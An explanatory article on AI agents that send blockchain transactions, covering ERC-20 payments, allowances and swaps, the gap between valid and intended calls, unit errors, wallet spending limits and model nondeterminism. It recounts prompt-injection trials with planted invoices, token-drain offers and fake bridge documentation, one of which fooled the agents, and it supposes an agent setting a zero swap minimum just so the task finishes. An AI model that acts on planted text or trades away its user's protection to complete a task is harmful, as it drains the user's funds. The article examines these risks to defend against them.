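# When AI Agents Call Smart Contracts: Probabilistic Decisions, Deterministic Execution and the Security Gaps Between Them

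## Smart contracts, transactions and AI agents

A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain that runs exactly as written whenever a valid transaction calls it. The blockchain is a ledger of accounts and balances maintained by computers called nodes, each of which keeps its own copy. Ethereum, which launched in 2015, is the most popular blockchain for smart contracts. Its contracts issue currencies, run exchanges and make loans.

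An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal by choosing and making tool calls, which are structured requests that ordinary software carries out, such as looking up a price or sending an email. Some agents now have a tool that sends blockchain transactions, which connects two very different kinds of program, the agent and the smart contract. The agent infers what to do from its instructions and whatever it has read, and it can be wrong. The contract checks a short list of coded conditions and moves the money if they hold, but it doesn't check whether the account's owner intended the call.

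### One payment, step by step

Suppose Maria owes Ben 25 USDC. USDC is a stablecoin, a token whose issuer (the American company Circle) backs each unit with one US dollar. The token is a smart contract that contains a table of balances and functions that change the table. To pay Ben, Maria has to get the contract to subtract 25 from her balance and add 25 to his.

Her wallet, the software that manages her keys, first writes a call. A call is a request to run one function of a contract with given arguments, the values the function works on. Here the call is `transfer(Ben, 25000000)`, where `transfer` is the function and the arguments are Ben's address and the amount. The amount is in base units, the whole numbers in which contracts count tokens. USDC has six decimal places, according to the developer documentation of Avalanche, another blockchain that carries the token, so one USDC is 1,000,000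 base units.

The wallet then encodes the call as bytes. ethereum.org's documentation page *Transactions* breaks down a real token transfer. The first four bytes identify the function, the next 32 hold the recipient's address, padded with zeros, and the last 32 hold the amount, 990,206,452. Those 68 bytes don't include the token's name or its number of decimals. The amount means about 990 tokens if the token has six decimals, but just under a billionth of a token if it has eighteen.

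Besides the call, the transaction contains the sender, the destination, a counter that numbers the account's transactions, and limits on the fee. The destination is the USDC contract, and Ben's address appears only inside the call. The fee pays for gas, the unit in which Ethereum measures computation. A plain transfer of ether, Ethereum's own currency, uses 21,000 gas. At a price of 200 billionths of an ether per unit, the transfer costs 0.0042 ether. A token payment uses more gas because it runs contract code.

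The signature comes last. A private key is a secret number that produces valid signatures for an account, so anyone who copies Maria's key can empty her account from any computer. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026), a survey of 317 works, compares the key to a bearer asset because whoever holds it has full authority over the account.

ethereum.org's page *Proof-of-stake (PoS)* follows the signed transaction from there. The wallet hands it to a node, which checks the signature and confirms that the account has enough ether. The node then adds it to the mempool, a list of transactions waiting for a place in a block, and passes it on to other nodes. Anyone who runs a node can therefore read Maria's payment before it happens, though some senders avoid this by going straight to specialised block builders. Every 12 seconds the protocol selects one validator, an operator who has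 put down a deposit of 32 ether, to propose the next block. The proposer takes transactions from the list, executes them and publishes the block.

During that execution, the USDC contract compares Maria's balance with 25,000,000. If she has enough, it subtracts the amount from her entry and adds it to Ben's. If she has only 20 USDC, the transaction reverts. A revert cancels all effects of a transaction when one of its conditions fails. Ben gets nothing and Maria keeps her 20 USDC, but she still pays for the gas that the attempt used.

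### Why every node must get the same answer

Each of the other nodes executes the transactions again on its own copy of the ledger rather than trusting the proposer's result, and the validators vote for the block only if the outcome matches. This works only if execution is deterministic. If two honest nodes could run the same payment and get different balances for Maria, one would accept her next payment and the other would reject it, and the nodes would no longer share a single ledger.

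ethereum.org's page *Ethereum Virtual Machine (EVM)*, on the part of each node's software that runs contracts, writes the requirement as a function:

Y(S, T) = S′

S is the old state (all accounts, balances and contract data), T is a set of valid transactions and S′ is the new state. Any node that starts from the same S and applies the same T in the same order reaches the same S′.

A contract cannot fetch a web page or query a language model during execution, because two nodes might receive different answers. Outside information has to arrive as data that someone has already put on the chain. Running every transaction on every node also protects users. According to ethereum.org's page on *attack and defense*, even a successful attacker on the network cannot drain arbitrary accounts, because a transfer without the owner's signature fails on every node.

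A transaction's result depends on the state S when it runs, so the same transaction can produce different results at different times. Algithami writes that a transaction produces identical results regardless of when or where it runs, but this is correct only about where. If Maria spends her balance on Monday night, a payment that would have succeeded earlier that day reverts on Tuesday, and every node agrees that it reverts.

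### Allowances, swaps and programmable wallets

USDC follows ERC-20, a common token interface that Fabian Vogelsteller proposed in 2015. In addition to `transfer`, ethereum.org's page *ERC-20 Token Standard* lists `approve` and `transferFrom`, which together let a contract collect tokens from a user. They work through an allowance, a standing permission for another address to move up to a set amount of the owner's tokens. If Maria calls `approve(exchange, 100000000)`, the exchange's contract may take up to 100 USDC from her, in one or more withdrawals, with no time limit and no further signature. The sample code in *Understand the ERC-20 token smart contract* allows a withdrawal only if the amount exceeds neither the owner's balance nor the remaining allowance.

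Users usually grant an allowance for a token swap, in which they exchange one token for another through a contract. Many exchange contracts hold a pool of two tokens and set the price by formula. In the simplest design, ignoring fees, the product of the two reserves stays constant. For example, a pool with 380,000 USDC and 100 WETH, a token that represents ether, has a product of 38 million. If Maria puts in 1,000 USDC, the pool holds 381,000 USDC and must keep 38,000,000 / 381,000 ≈ 99.74 WETH, so she receives about 0.262 WETH. But if someone else buys 4 WETH just before her, her 1,000 USDC buys only about 0.242 WETH.

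Maria can guard against this by setting a minimum output, the smallest amount a trader will accept from a swap. "Swap 1000 USDC for at least 0.25 WETH" succeeds in the first case and reverts in the second.

The accounts described so far are each controlled by one private key, and a correct signature authorises any transaction. A smart-contract wallet is an account whose rules for authorising transactions are themselves contract code. Maria could have one that accepts her own signature for any transaction and her agent's signature only for payments under 50 USDC. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of agents and blockchains, describes the dominant standard for such wallets, ERC-4337. Under this standard, the user or agent signs a description of the desired operation, an intermediary bundles several of these into an ordinary transaction, and a shared contract has each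 wallet's code validate its own operation before any of them executes. According to measurements cited in the review, creating a basic wallet of this kind uses 381,489 gas, about 18 times as much as a plain ether transfer. A newer standard, EIP-7702, lets an existing key-controlled account use contract code.

### Finality, and who can still intervene

Maria's payment is not quite settled once it is in a block, because nodes may briefly disagree about which block comes next. Ethereum groups its 12-second slots into epochs of 32 slots, or 6.4 minutes, and validators vote on checkpoints at the epoch boundaries. Once validators holding two-thirds of the deposited ether have voted for a checkpoint and then for the next one, the first checkpoint and all the blocks before it are final. This takes at least two epochs, and in practice about 15 minutes. According to *Proof-of-stake (PoS)*, an attacker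 would have to lose at least a third of all deposited ether to reverse a final block.

A bank can recall a transfer because it keeps the ledger, but no single party keeps a blockchain's ledger, so there is normally nobody who can reverse a transaction. Even ordinary mistakes can therefore cause lasting losses. For example, users have sent ERC-20 tokens to contracts that have no function for sending them on. At least $83.7 million worth of tokens were stuck this way by June 2024, according to *ERC-20 Token Standard*.

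The exceptions are contracts written to include an administrator. Under Circle's design document for the USDC contract, the company controls several special roles. One can freeze an address so that it can neither send nor receive USDC, another can pause all transfers, and a third can replace the contract's code. Issuers use such powers. After the theft from the exchange Binance on 29 October 2026, Tether, which issues the stablecoin USDT, froze more than $1.5 billion of its tokens and said it did so within 30 minutes (The Paypers, *Tether freezes USD 1.5 bln in USDT after Binance hack*, 2026). Circle froze another $823 million, according to Chowdhary's *How Circle and Tether Froze Billions From the Binance Hack* (2026).

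A freeze blocks the next transfer but leaves the tokens where they are. Getting the money back to its owner takes a further step. Tether has returned money by reissuing tokens, about 1.2 billion USDT across all its fraud and theft cases. Without new code, none of the roles in Circle's document can move 25 USDC from Ben back to Maria. Freezing and reissuing also work only for tokens whose issuer has those powers, and ether has no such issuer. When an attacker drained about $50 million from a fund called The DAO in 2016, the Ethereum community changed the network's software to recover it.

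### How an agent acts

A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when software runs it in a loop. The software gives the model a context, which is all the text the model reads, including the instructions, the user's request, a description of the available tools and the results of earlier steps. The model produces a tool call, and the software executes it and adds the result to the context. The model then runs again on the longer text.

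Suppose Maria tells her agent to pay Ben's invoice. The model first produces a call to a document tool, which returns the invoice as text with an amount of 25 USDC and an address. It calls a balance tool, which returns 140,000,000. Then it calls a payment tool with the address and the amount, and the software behind that tool encodes the call, obtains a signature and submits the transaction. When the receipt arrives, the model reports to Maria that Ben has been paid.

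The model chose that address and amount by sampling from probabilities, as it chooses every other word, so a second run may choose differently. The invoice was also in the same context as Maria's instructions, so a sentence planted in it could have altered the payment. Algithami divides the process into six stages: observe, reason, plan, authorise, execute and verify. Early errors carry through to the end, and authorisation is the natural stage to catch them because a payment can still be refused without loss, while correcting it after execution may be impossible.

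### Five ways to connect an agent to a blockchain

The damage a bad tool call can do depends on who can sign transactions. Algithami's January 2026 survey sorts existing systems into five patterns, roughly according to who has that power.

With *read-only analytics*, the agent answers questions about the chain ("What changed in the last 24 hours?") but cannot send transactions. It can still cost its user money by giving bad advice, for instance if a data provider feeds it false prices.

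In *intent generation*, the agent drafts a plan and the user decides whether to sign it. Asked for a low-risk return on 10,000 USDC, the agent lists candidate plans, simulates each on a copy of the current blockchain state, and shows the best ones with a preview. Safety depends on whether the preview is accurate and whether the user reads it properly. Algithami acknowledges that people often don't read long, technical previews properly in a moving market.

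*Delegated execution* is the first pattern in which the agent acts by itself. The user's smart-contract wallet recognises a separate key for the agent and accepts it only within limits. For example, the agent might be restricted to certain contracts and functions, and to spending 100 USDC a day until Friday. The chain enforces these limits, so they hold even if an attacker takes full control of the agent. However, they can't make up for a badly written permission. A rule that names a trusted contract but not the permitted functions may let through an approval that nobody considered.

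Under *autonomous signing*, the agent gets signatures for whatever transactions its strategy requires without a human approving each one, which suits market-making or running a treasury. A careful design still keeps the key away from the agent, and may split it into shares on separate machines or lock it in isolated hardware that signs only after a policy check. Those checks mostly run off-chain, so the user has to trust the operator's infrastructure, whereas delegated execution relies on the wallet's own code.

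In *multi-agent workflows*, one agent proposes a transaction, others examine it and vote on-chain, and a deliberately simple executor carries out whatever passes. Algithami stresses the risk of collusion most. The survey also notes elsewhere that many agents share similar underlying models, which seems at least as worrying because verifiers built on the same model may well all make the same mistake.

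Algithami ranks the five in order of rising authority and risk. The highest-ranked, a workflow in which no agent can act alone, doesn't really fit this order because it gives each agent less authority than autonomous signing does. Algithami also recommends it as the safer arrangement for high-value systems.

Agents already hold wallets and trade, and the exchange Coinbase lets them do so under trading limits. Xia and colleagues examine 20 industry projects, including PAN Network, where agents find one another's services, negotiate prices and settle payments. Shared standards are less developed, and of the 13 Ethereum standards that Xia and colleagues class as specific to AI or agents, two have reached final status.

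## Why a contract carries out a valid call that nobody intended

### What the nodes and the contract check

Both the nodes and the USDC contract check Maria's payment before any money moves. The nodes go first and check the transaction as a whole. *Transaction validation*, a documentation page for Hyperledger Besu, one of the programs that run Ethereum nodes, lists seven checks. The transaction must be well formed and must come from a valid sender, which the node works out from the signature. Its number must be high enough, so that nobody can submit the same payment twice. The account must have enough ether, the gas limit must be high enough, and the sender must have any permissions the network requires. The chain ID must also be correct, so that nobody can take a payment Maria signed for Ethereum and reuse it on another blockchain.

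Then the contract applies its own conditions: Maria must have enough tokens, and Circle must not have frozen either address or paused the token.

None of these checks tests what Maria wanted, and a transaction has no field in which she could state it. The signature shows that someone with her key signed exactly these bytes. The token standard, *ERC-20* (Vogelsteller and Buterin, 2015), comes closest to addressing intent when it specifies that `transferFrom` should fail unless the owner has "deliberately authorized" the party collecting the tokens. In practice an allowance serves as the authorisation, and it looks the same whether Maria chose it or a malicious website tricked her agent into granting it.

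If an agent pays with a card credential made for one purchase, the issuer checks the merchant, amount and expiry date before any money moves. *Signed but Unbound* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) points out that the token contract is the only enforcer on a public blockchain. The contract checks only the fields that the wallet signed.

### Valid calls and intended calls

Let V be the set of calls that are valid in the current state, and I the set of calls that would have the intended effect, meaning the change in balances and permissions that the user wanted. A call in both sets does what Maria wants. A call in I but not in V, such as the payment to Ben when she has only 20 USDC, reverts. A call in neither set also reverts. The danger is a call in V but outside I:

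V \ I = {valid calls that do not have the intended effect}

Here the contract moves the money and no error message appears.

V is usually far larger than I. With 140 USDC in her wallet, Maria can validly send any of 140,000,001 amounts, counting zero, to almost any of about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ possible addresses, and she wants just one of those calls. The rules exclude changes that would corrupt the ledger, such as lowering one balance without raising another, and according to Ethereum's formal specification, far more state changes are invalid than valid. But a payment of the wrong amount can still be valid, because a ledger on which Ben has received 2,500 USDC is as consistent as one on which he has received 25.

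Both sets change with the state. If Maria spends her balance, the payment to Ben drops out of V. If the price of WETH moves, a swap may drop out of I but stay in V.

Any node can check whether a call is valid, but nobody can check in the same way whether the user intended it. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (Bhatia and Neuman, 2026) argues that this is because intent has no formal definition, so a program can only estimate whether an action does what the user wanted. Nobody can confirm the estimate even afterwards, since a user who accepts the result may merely be tolerating it. The paper recommends that systems report the validity check and the intent estimate separately, and require more confidence for actions that are harder to reverse.

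This seems too pessimistic about a payment like Maria's. She could write down the payee, token and amount, and a program could check whether the call matches them exactly. The argument is much stronger for a request like "find me a low-risk return on 10,000 USDC", where two careful people might disagree about which calls belong in I.

Maria's note would be a simple mandate, the user's approved terms for a payment. You and colleagues use the mandate in place of I, which makes the gap testable. They define the authority gap as every sequence of transactions that a holder of the signed authorisation could cause but the mandate doesn't allow. The definition covers sequences because single calls can mislead. For example, an allowance of ten tokens permits two payments of five, but a mandate for one payment of ten doesn't. However, an empty authority gap doesn't guarantee that the user gets what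 she wanted. If the agent writes "2,500 USDC" into the mandate and Maria approves it without reading it, the signed authorisation can match the mandate and Ben still gets 2,500.

Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's co-founder, proposes a partial solution to this problem. According to ForkLog's *Vitalik Buterin Advocates for Transaction Simulation to Enhance Crypto Wallet Security* (2026), he sees security as keeping the system's behaviour close to the user's intent. Because that intent is too complex for even the user to access easily, he suggests that users express it in several overlapping ways and that the system act only when these agree.

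### A decimals error and a cents error

Suppose Maria asks her agent to pay Ben 25 USDC. USDC has 6 decimals, so the correct argument is 25 × 10⁶ base units. WETH and many other tokens have 18 decimals, and an agent that assumes 18 here will request 25 × 10¹⁸ base units, which is 25 trillion USDC. No wallet has that much, so the call reverts. If the token uses Ethereum's standard error for this case, the error includes the balance and the amount needed, which gives the agent a good clue to its mistake.

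Now suppose the agent mistakes cents for dollars. This is easy to do because some payment systems state prices in cents. *Signed, Valid, and Unauthorized* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) reports that mandates in Google's Agent Payments Protocol do this, so 25 dollars would appear as 2500. The agent requests 2,500 USDC, and the call succeeds if the wallet holds that much.

| What the agent does | Argument (base units) | Amount in USDC | Wallet with 140 USDC | Wallet with 5,000 USDC |
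|---|---|---|---|---|
| Converts correctly | 25,000,000 | 25 | Pays | Pays |
| Assumes 18 decimals | 25 × 10¹⁸ | 25 trillion | Reverts | Reverts |
| Takes cents for dollars | 2,500,000,000 | 2,500 | Reverts | Pays |
| Forgets to convert | 25 | 0.000025 | Pays | Pays |

If the agent multiplies the intended amount a by a factor k, the contract pays whenever k × a is no more than the balance. With 140 USDC in Maria's wallet, the balance check blocks only payments of more than 5.6 times the intended amount. With 5,000 USDC, the agent can pay up to 200 times that amount. The check never stops an underpayment, and ERC-20 requires contracts to treat a transfer of zero as normal.

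The contract therefore stops an error only if one of its conditions happens to rule it out. The balance condition exists to stop people from spending tokens they don't have, so it catches the decimals error only by chance. It also catches fewer errors when the account holds more tokens and there is more to lose.

The contract can't easily catch a unit error. The ERC-20 function `transfer` takes a whole number and uses it unchanged. Wallets use another function, `decimals`, which is optional, to place the decimal point on the screen. Agents have sent the wrong amount of real money, as in the Lobstar Wilde transfer.

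### Wrong recipients, unlimited allowances and swaps without a minimum

A call can have the right amount and still be harmful. `transfer(Mallory, 25000000)` passes the same checks as the payment to Ben. A separate verifier may not help, because it may compare the payment with the wrong requirements. In x402, Coinbase's protocol for paying for web resources, a service called a facilitator compares the signed payment with the recipient and amount that the merchant's server requested. If the server substitutes a look-alike address, a payment to that address passes. In a study by You and colleagues, this check accepted 690 of 780 signed objects that could break the buyer's mandate when the merchant wrote the requirements, and 120 when the requirements came from the mandate.

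Another harmful call is `approve(exchange, 2²⁵⁶ − 1)`, which grants an unlimited allowance by using the largest number the argument can hold. ERC-20 doesn't require `approve` to compare the amount with the owner's balance, so the call can succeed even from an empty wallet. The decimals error can therefore succeed here too. An agent that means to approve 25 USDC but assumes 18 decimals grants an allowance of 25 trillion. No balance changes, so Maria may notice nothing until the exchange's contract, or someone who has found a flaw in it, takes all her USDC. An allowance can also remain in place after the payment it was for.

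Finally, an agent can swap 1,000 USDC with a minimum output of 0 WETH. In the pool described earlier, Maria would expect about 0.262 WETH, but this swap also succeeds if she gets 0.01, and other traders can exploit that. The minimum output is the only place in the call where she can specify what result she would accept. An agent trying to finish its task may choose zero because the swap then never reverts over the price.

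### Is the mismatch new?

People also send valid calls they didn't intend, and sometimes their tokens get stuck in contracts that can't transfer them out. ethereum.org's *Transactions* describes "blind signing", in which users approve a call whose data field contains bytes they can't read. *What I Sign Is Not What I See* (2026) finds that popular wallets still do little to explain what a signature will do.

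Systems without a language model or a blockchain can also carry out valid instructions that nobody intended. In August 2012, a faulty update caused the American firm Knight Capital's trading software to send millions of unintended orders to the stock market. The orders were valid, so the exchanges filled them, and the firm lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes.

Two reviews from 2026 acknowledge that automated payment is old and examine what agents add. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points to the combination of autonomous payment with open-ended reasoning, untrusted tools and attacks written in ordinary language. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) gives a similar list and notes that a conventional trading algorithm usually works within one institution and one strategy, under the firm's own risk controls.

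Agents differ from people in some ways and from bots in others. Speed separates them from people, but not from trading bots, which are at least as fast. Suppose a person and an agent each get one payment in a thousand wrong, independently each time. A person who makes ten payments a month will probably go more than five years without an error. An agent that makes a thousand payments a day has a 63% chance of at least one error on the first day (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that the chance to intervene may also pass before anyone looks, unless the designers build in points for review.

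Agents differ from bots mainly in their open-ended choice of action. A trading bot's developer decides in advance which contracts and functions it will use. If the bot can only swap on two exchanges, a bug may make it swap badly, but it won't grant a stranger an allowance. An agent with a general transaction tool can produce any call in V.

Whether the agent pauses for confirmation depends on how its owner sets it up. Mao and colleagues distinguish four levels of autonomy. At the lowest, people take every action themselves, and at the highest, they set goals and constraints but don't review individual transactions. Confirmation is an imperfect safeguard because people often sign what they don't understand, but Maria would have a fair chance of noticing 2,500 on the screen where she expected 25.

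Agents also read text from strangers while deciding what to do. *Proof-Gated Signing* (2026) describes trials in which Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku each attempted ten tasks using a wallet on a test blockchain. Six of the tasks contained planted text, such as an invoice with an attacker's address, an offer of free tokens designed to drain the wallet, and documentation for a fake bridge, a service that claims to move tokens between blockchains. Both models ignored the invoice and a fake exchange pool. Opus also declined the free tokens and a request to transfer ownership, while Haiku reported trying to accept the tokens and transfer ownership before a safety filter blocked it.

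The attack that succeeded used fake infrastructure. This makes sense because a user who asks to bridge tokens does want the agent to deposit them in a bridge contract, and nothing in the request shows that this particular bridge is fake. Twenty trials are too few to give a reliable rate, and the agents had been told they were on a test network, which may have made them more careful. A person could fall for the same documentation, so agents differ from people here only in degree, but a bot that reads only prices and balances would never read that documentation.

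### Determinism as the remedy

Deterministic execution is arguably more of a help than a problem. An agent may disobey a prompt that tells it never to spend more than 10 USDC, but the same limit in a wallet's code holds every time, which is why delegated execution is appealing.

Algithami gives the example of an agent that pays for a streaming subscription of 10 USDC a month. The user's smart-contract wallet accepts a payment from the agent's key only if the recipient is the streaming service, the amount is at most 10 USDC (10 × 10⁶ base units), 30 days have passed since the last payment and the key has not expired. Someone who takes over the agent can therefore spend at most 10 USDC of the user's money a month, and only on the subscription.

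Each condition of this kind removes calls from V. If Maria's wallet allowed her agent to call only `transfer` on USDC, with Ben as the recipient and a maximum of 30 USDC, it would reject the payment of 2,500, the payment to Mallory and the unlimited allowance. It would still allow the agent to send 28 USDC or pay the same invoice twice. The person who sets the limit can also make the same mistake as the agent. If the subscription's developer wrote 10 × 10¹⁸ for the cap, the cap would be 10 trillion USDC, and every node would enforce it.

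*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) applies the idea to more complicated terms. For each call, the agent must supply a proof that the call keeps to the terms, and a small program checks it. If the proof is wrong, nothing runs and the agent receives the reason. The trusted program can stay simple because checking a proof is easy, even when finding one is hard, and the finding is left to the untrusted agent. In one example, an agent arranging a trip may spend at most 2,000, disclose information only to the consulate and book only hotels rated at least 7. The traveller wants a good hotel, but the terms specify only a rating, so a call with a correct proof can still book a bad hotel with inflated ratings.

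For some tasks, even a stand-in is hard to find. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes smart contracts that withhold an agent's payment if the work breaks coded constraints, such as a limit on computing resources. But a contract can't assess the quality of complex work, so the proposal adds an AI judge that returns pass or fail. The contract will carry out a mistaken verdict as reliably as a correct one, so part of the original problem has moved from the agent to the judge.

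Deterministic execution can therefore enforce whatever part of the intent someone can write down correctly as a condition. Xia and colleagues identify three steps in getting from a plain-language request to a proof that execution satisfied it: understanding the request, finding and executing a solution, and proving the result. They find no system that automates more than one of these steps.

### Two accounts of the tension

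Algithami calls the fundamental tension between probabilistic agents and deterministic, irreversible contracts an "impedance mismatch", an engineering term for circuits that pass signals poorly between them. Even rare agent failures can be catastrophic when nobody can undo them. The survey therefore calls for research on methods to guarantee that an agent's outputs stay within formal limits, structured statements of intent between the model and the contract, and monitors that can pause an agent or revoke its permissions.

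Gong draws the same contrast, comparing agents with Bitcoin miners, which follow fixed rules and don't interpret anyone's goals. But Gong treats the problem mainly as one of delegation. A person or firm gives authority to an agent, which relies on a model, data providers and a wallet operator, and Gong asks whether every step stayed within what the person or firm authorised. A contract can enforce a spending limit but can't determine whether a malicious web page manipulated the agent, or whether a data service delivered anything useful. Gong would therefore put hard limits close to the wallet, and have off-chain systems interpret the mandate, keep records and refer doubtful cases to people.

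Gong's account fits the cents error better. An agent with no randomness could still confuse cents with dollars, and would do so every time. Knight Capital's software also followed fixed rules. But an erratic agent can do little damage if it can only send Ben 25 USDC once. The loss occurs when a wrong call has enough authority behind it, no condition blocks it, and nobody can reverse it.

Algithami's contrast matters more for testing. A language model may handle a payment correctly in a test and then fail on the next run with the same inputs, whereas a deterministic program would repeat its correct result. The model's developer can therefore only estimate how often it will go wrong.

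## How an agent's uncertainty becomes a definite transaction

### From many probabilities to one call

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words and numbers. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a single step with a customer-support agent that is about to choose an action. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a score z, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

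pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature, which controls how strongly the highest score dominates. In the example, looking up the order scores 2.5, escalating the case 1.35, asking a question 1.0 and refusing −1.0. At T = 1, their probabilities are 63.7%, 20.2%, 14.2% and 1.9%. The probability of looking up the order rises to 86.9% at T = 0.5 and falls to 45.3% at T = 2.

Software called a decoder then picks one token, usually by drawing a pseudo-random number between 0 and 1. A number below 0.637 selects the lookup, one between 0.637 and 0.839 selects escalation, and so on. The decoder adds only the chosen token to the context, so the text contains no record of the other three options. The model then computes new probabilities for the next token.

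Suppose Ben's invoice gives the amount as "2500" without saying whether that means dollars or cents. The model assigns a probability of 55% to paying 25 USDC and 45% to paying 2,500, and the decoder happens to pick 25. The next month's invoice gives the amount as "25.00 USDC", and the model assigns that amount a probability of 99.9%. In both months the wallet encodes `transfer(Ben, 25000000)` as the same 68 bytes, because the call has no field for confidence. A developer could write a contract with such a field, but the contract could not check the number the agent put in it.

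The uncertainty is often resolved before the model reaches the call, because agents usually write out some reasoning first. If the decoder picks "25 dollars" in that reasoning, the phrase becomes part of the context, and the model will probably assign the matching amount a probability close to 100% when it writes the payment. Anyone who inspected only the probabilities of the final call would see no sign of the earlier uncertainty.

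Token probabilities can also overstate a model's uncertainty. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "Paris" and "It's Paris", which are different strings with the same meaning. Similarly, a model may split its probability between upper-case and lower-case spellings of Ben's address without being uncertain about whom to pay.

### Variation between runs is different from error

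"Probabilistic" can mean that an agent does different things on the same input, or that it may be wrong. The agent in the earlier example makes the same error every time, because it always mistakes cents for dollars. Another agent might check the balance before reading the invoice on some runs and after reading it on others, which does no harm.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) measures an agent's consistency separately from its accuracy. The evaluator runs a task several times and computes a consistency score of (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds half the time scores 0, and an agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1.

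Alqithami attributes the variation to sampling, the random draw described above. Setting the temperature to zero removes the draw, because the decoder then always takes the most probable token. In practice, the output can still vary. Thinking Machines Lab (*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 2025) sent a large Qwen model the same request, "Tell me about Richard Feynman", 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 runs were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 runs began giving Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

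The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers to limited precision, so the order in which they add them can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. Providers process many users' requests in batches, and the batch size can change the order in which the chip adds. Maria's agent may therefore get slightly different scores depending on how many other people are using the service at that moment. These differences can change which token is chosen when two are nearly tied, but they hardly matter when one is far ahead.

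Researchers disagree somewhat about whether batching explains all the variation in a model's output. Thinking Machines Lab reports that the computations in a model's forward pass repeat exactly if the batch is the same. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) disputes the assumption that a temperature of zero, a fixed random seed and one request at a time guarantee the same output, and also attributes variation to the order in which some chips schedule their work. The answer may well depend on the hardware and software. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that storing numbers more precisely reduces the differences but doesn't guarantee that they disappear.

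Even a perfectly repeatable model can act differently on Tuesday because the agent has read a new balance or a changed web page.

### What reproducible and provable inference can establish

Thinking Machines Lab fixed the batching problem by rewriting the relevant operations so that they always add numbers in the same order. All 1,000 answers about Feynman then matched. In a separate test on a smaller model, the change increased the time for 1,000 short requests from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes building the method into SGLang, a widely used program for serving models. *LLM-42* (2026) proposes a different method: the server generates tokens speculatively and then verifies them.

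A sampled run can be repeated exactly, even at a temperature above zero, if the seed, the context and the numerical conditions are the same. A pseudo-random generator that starts from the same seed produces the same draws.

Reproducibility is useful after something has gone wrong. Suppose Maria's agent pays 2,500 USDC and nobody knows why. If the operator saved the context, the model version, the seed and the results of every tool call, an investigator can replay the run and get the same payment. The investigator can then delete a suspicious sentence from the invoice and run it again. If the amount changes to 25, the sentence caused the higher payment. If the run weren't reproducible, the change might be due to chance.

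But a repeatable answer can be wrong every time. With the ambiguous invoice, sampling gives Maria a 45% chance of paying 2,500. A temperature of zero always selects the 55% option, so she pays the same amount every time, even if it is wrong. Hydari and Iqbal similarly note that taking the most probable token at each step can reduce quality by producing repetitive text.

Proof that a particular model produced an output has the same limitation. A provider can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the model's weights, the numbers that define it, and then prove that those weights turned a given input into a given output. Alternatively, a chip can run the model in an isolated area and sign a record of what it ran. *DiFR* (2025) describes a simpler method for fully reproducible computation, in which a verifier reruns the model and checks that the result matches exactly. This gets harder when providers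 use different chips and software, because the verifier has to tolerate small numerical differences. When two tokens are nearly tied, it may have to accept either one.

A proof of this kind would expose a provider that substituted a cheaper model, or an operator who replaced Ben's address after the model had written it. Gong reasonably counts deterministic inference and verifiable computation as part of the infrastructure that agent payments need. But if the model reads a forged invoice and pays the forger, the proof will still be valid. An operator who can choose the seed could also rerun the agent until it happens to pay a preferred recipient, and that run would have a valid proof too. The system therefore has to fix the seed in advance.

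### How small error rates add up

If an agent gets each transaction wrong with probability p, it gets one right with probability 1 − p. If the errors are independent, it gets n in a row right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one error is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 0.1% and n = 1,000, this gives the 63% mentioned earlier. To keep the chance of any error in 1,000 transactions below 1%, the agent would need an error rate of about one in 100,000.

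Independence of errors is a strong assumption when many agents use the same model. If 1,000 agents each make one payment a day with an error rate of 0.1%, there is on average one error a day, whether or not the errors are related. If the errors are independent, most days have no error or one, and a day with ten or more comes about once in nine million days. At the opposite extreme, all the agents fail together, perhaps because a model update changed how they read amounts in cents. The chance of any error on a given day is then 0.1% instead of 63%, but when they fail, all 1,000 payments are wrong. Real agents probably fall somewhere between these extremes. Their position matters a great deal to an insurer or an exchange, but it can't be determined from the average error rate.

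The same difficulty arises within a single task. Multiplying the success rates of an agent's steps can give the wrong success rate for the whole task, as Lin and colleagues show with a simple example. Two steps each succeed half the time, so the product is a quarter. But if both steps succeed when the same coin lands heads, the task succeeds half the time, and if one needs heads and the other needs tails, it never succeeds.

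They also measured the effect with a small Qwen model doing simulated household chores. Multiplying the success rates of the first 20 steps implied that 49.0% of runs would complete them without an error, but 62.2% did. The errors clustered in some runs, so more of the others had none.

### When acting is worth the risk

Let g be the gain if the call is right, l the loss if it is wrong, and q the probability that it is right. Acting is worth qg − (1 − q)l on average, and doing nothing is worth zero. The agent should therefore act only if

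q > l / (l + g)

Suppose a correct payment saves Maria $1 worth of time and a wrong one loses her $1,000. To break even, the agent must be right with probability 1,000/1,001, or about 99.9%. An agent that is right 99% of the time loses her about $9 per payment on average, and the call with a 55% chance of being right loses her about $449. Even an error rate of exactly 0.1% is slightly too high, because out of 1,000 payments she gains $999 from the correct ones and loses $1,000 on the wrong one.

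The threshold falls if doing nothing also costs money. If Maria would owe a $20 late fee, acting only has to be better than losing $20, so the condition becomes q > (l − 20)/(l + g), or about 97.9%. There may also be better options than paying or not paying, such as asking Maria. For this reason, Lin and colleagues argue that a single risk threshold is often the wrong rule for agents. Opening the wrong file and emailing the wrong person may be equally likely, but only the first is easy to undo. They propose that the system estimate how much each possible intervention would improve the expected result, and choose on that basis.

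Either rule needs q, the probability that this particular call is right. The agent's average success rate is a poor substitute because it is the same for the ambiguous invoice and the clear one.

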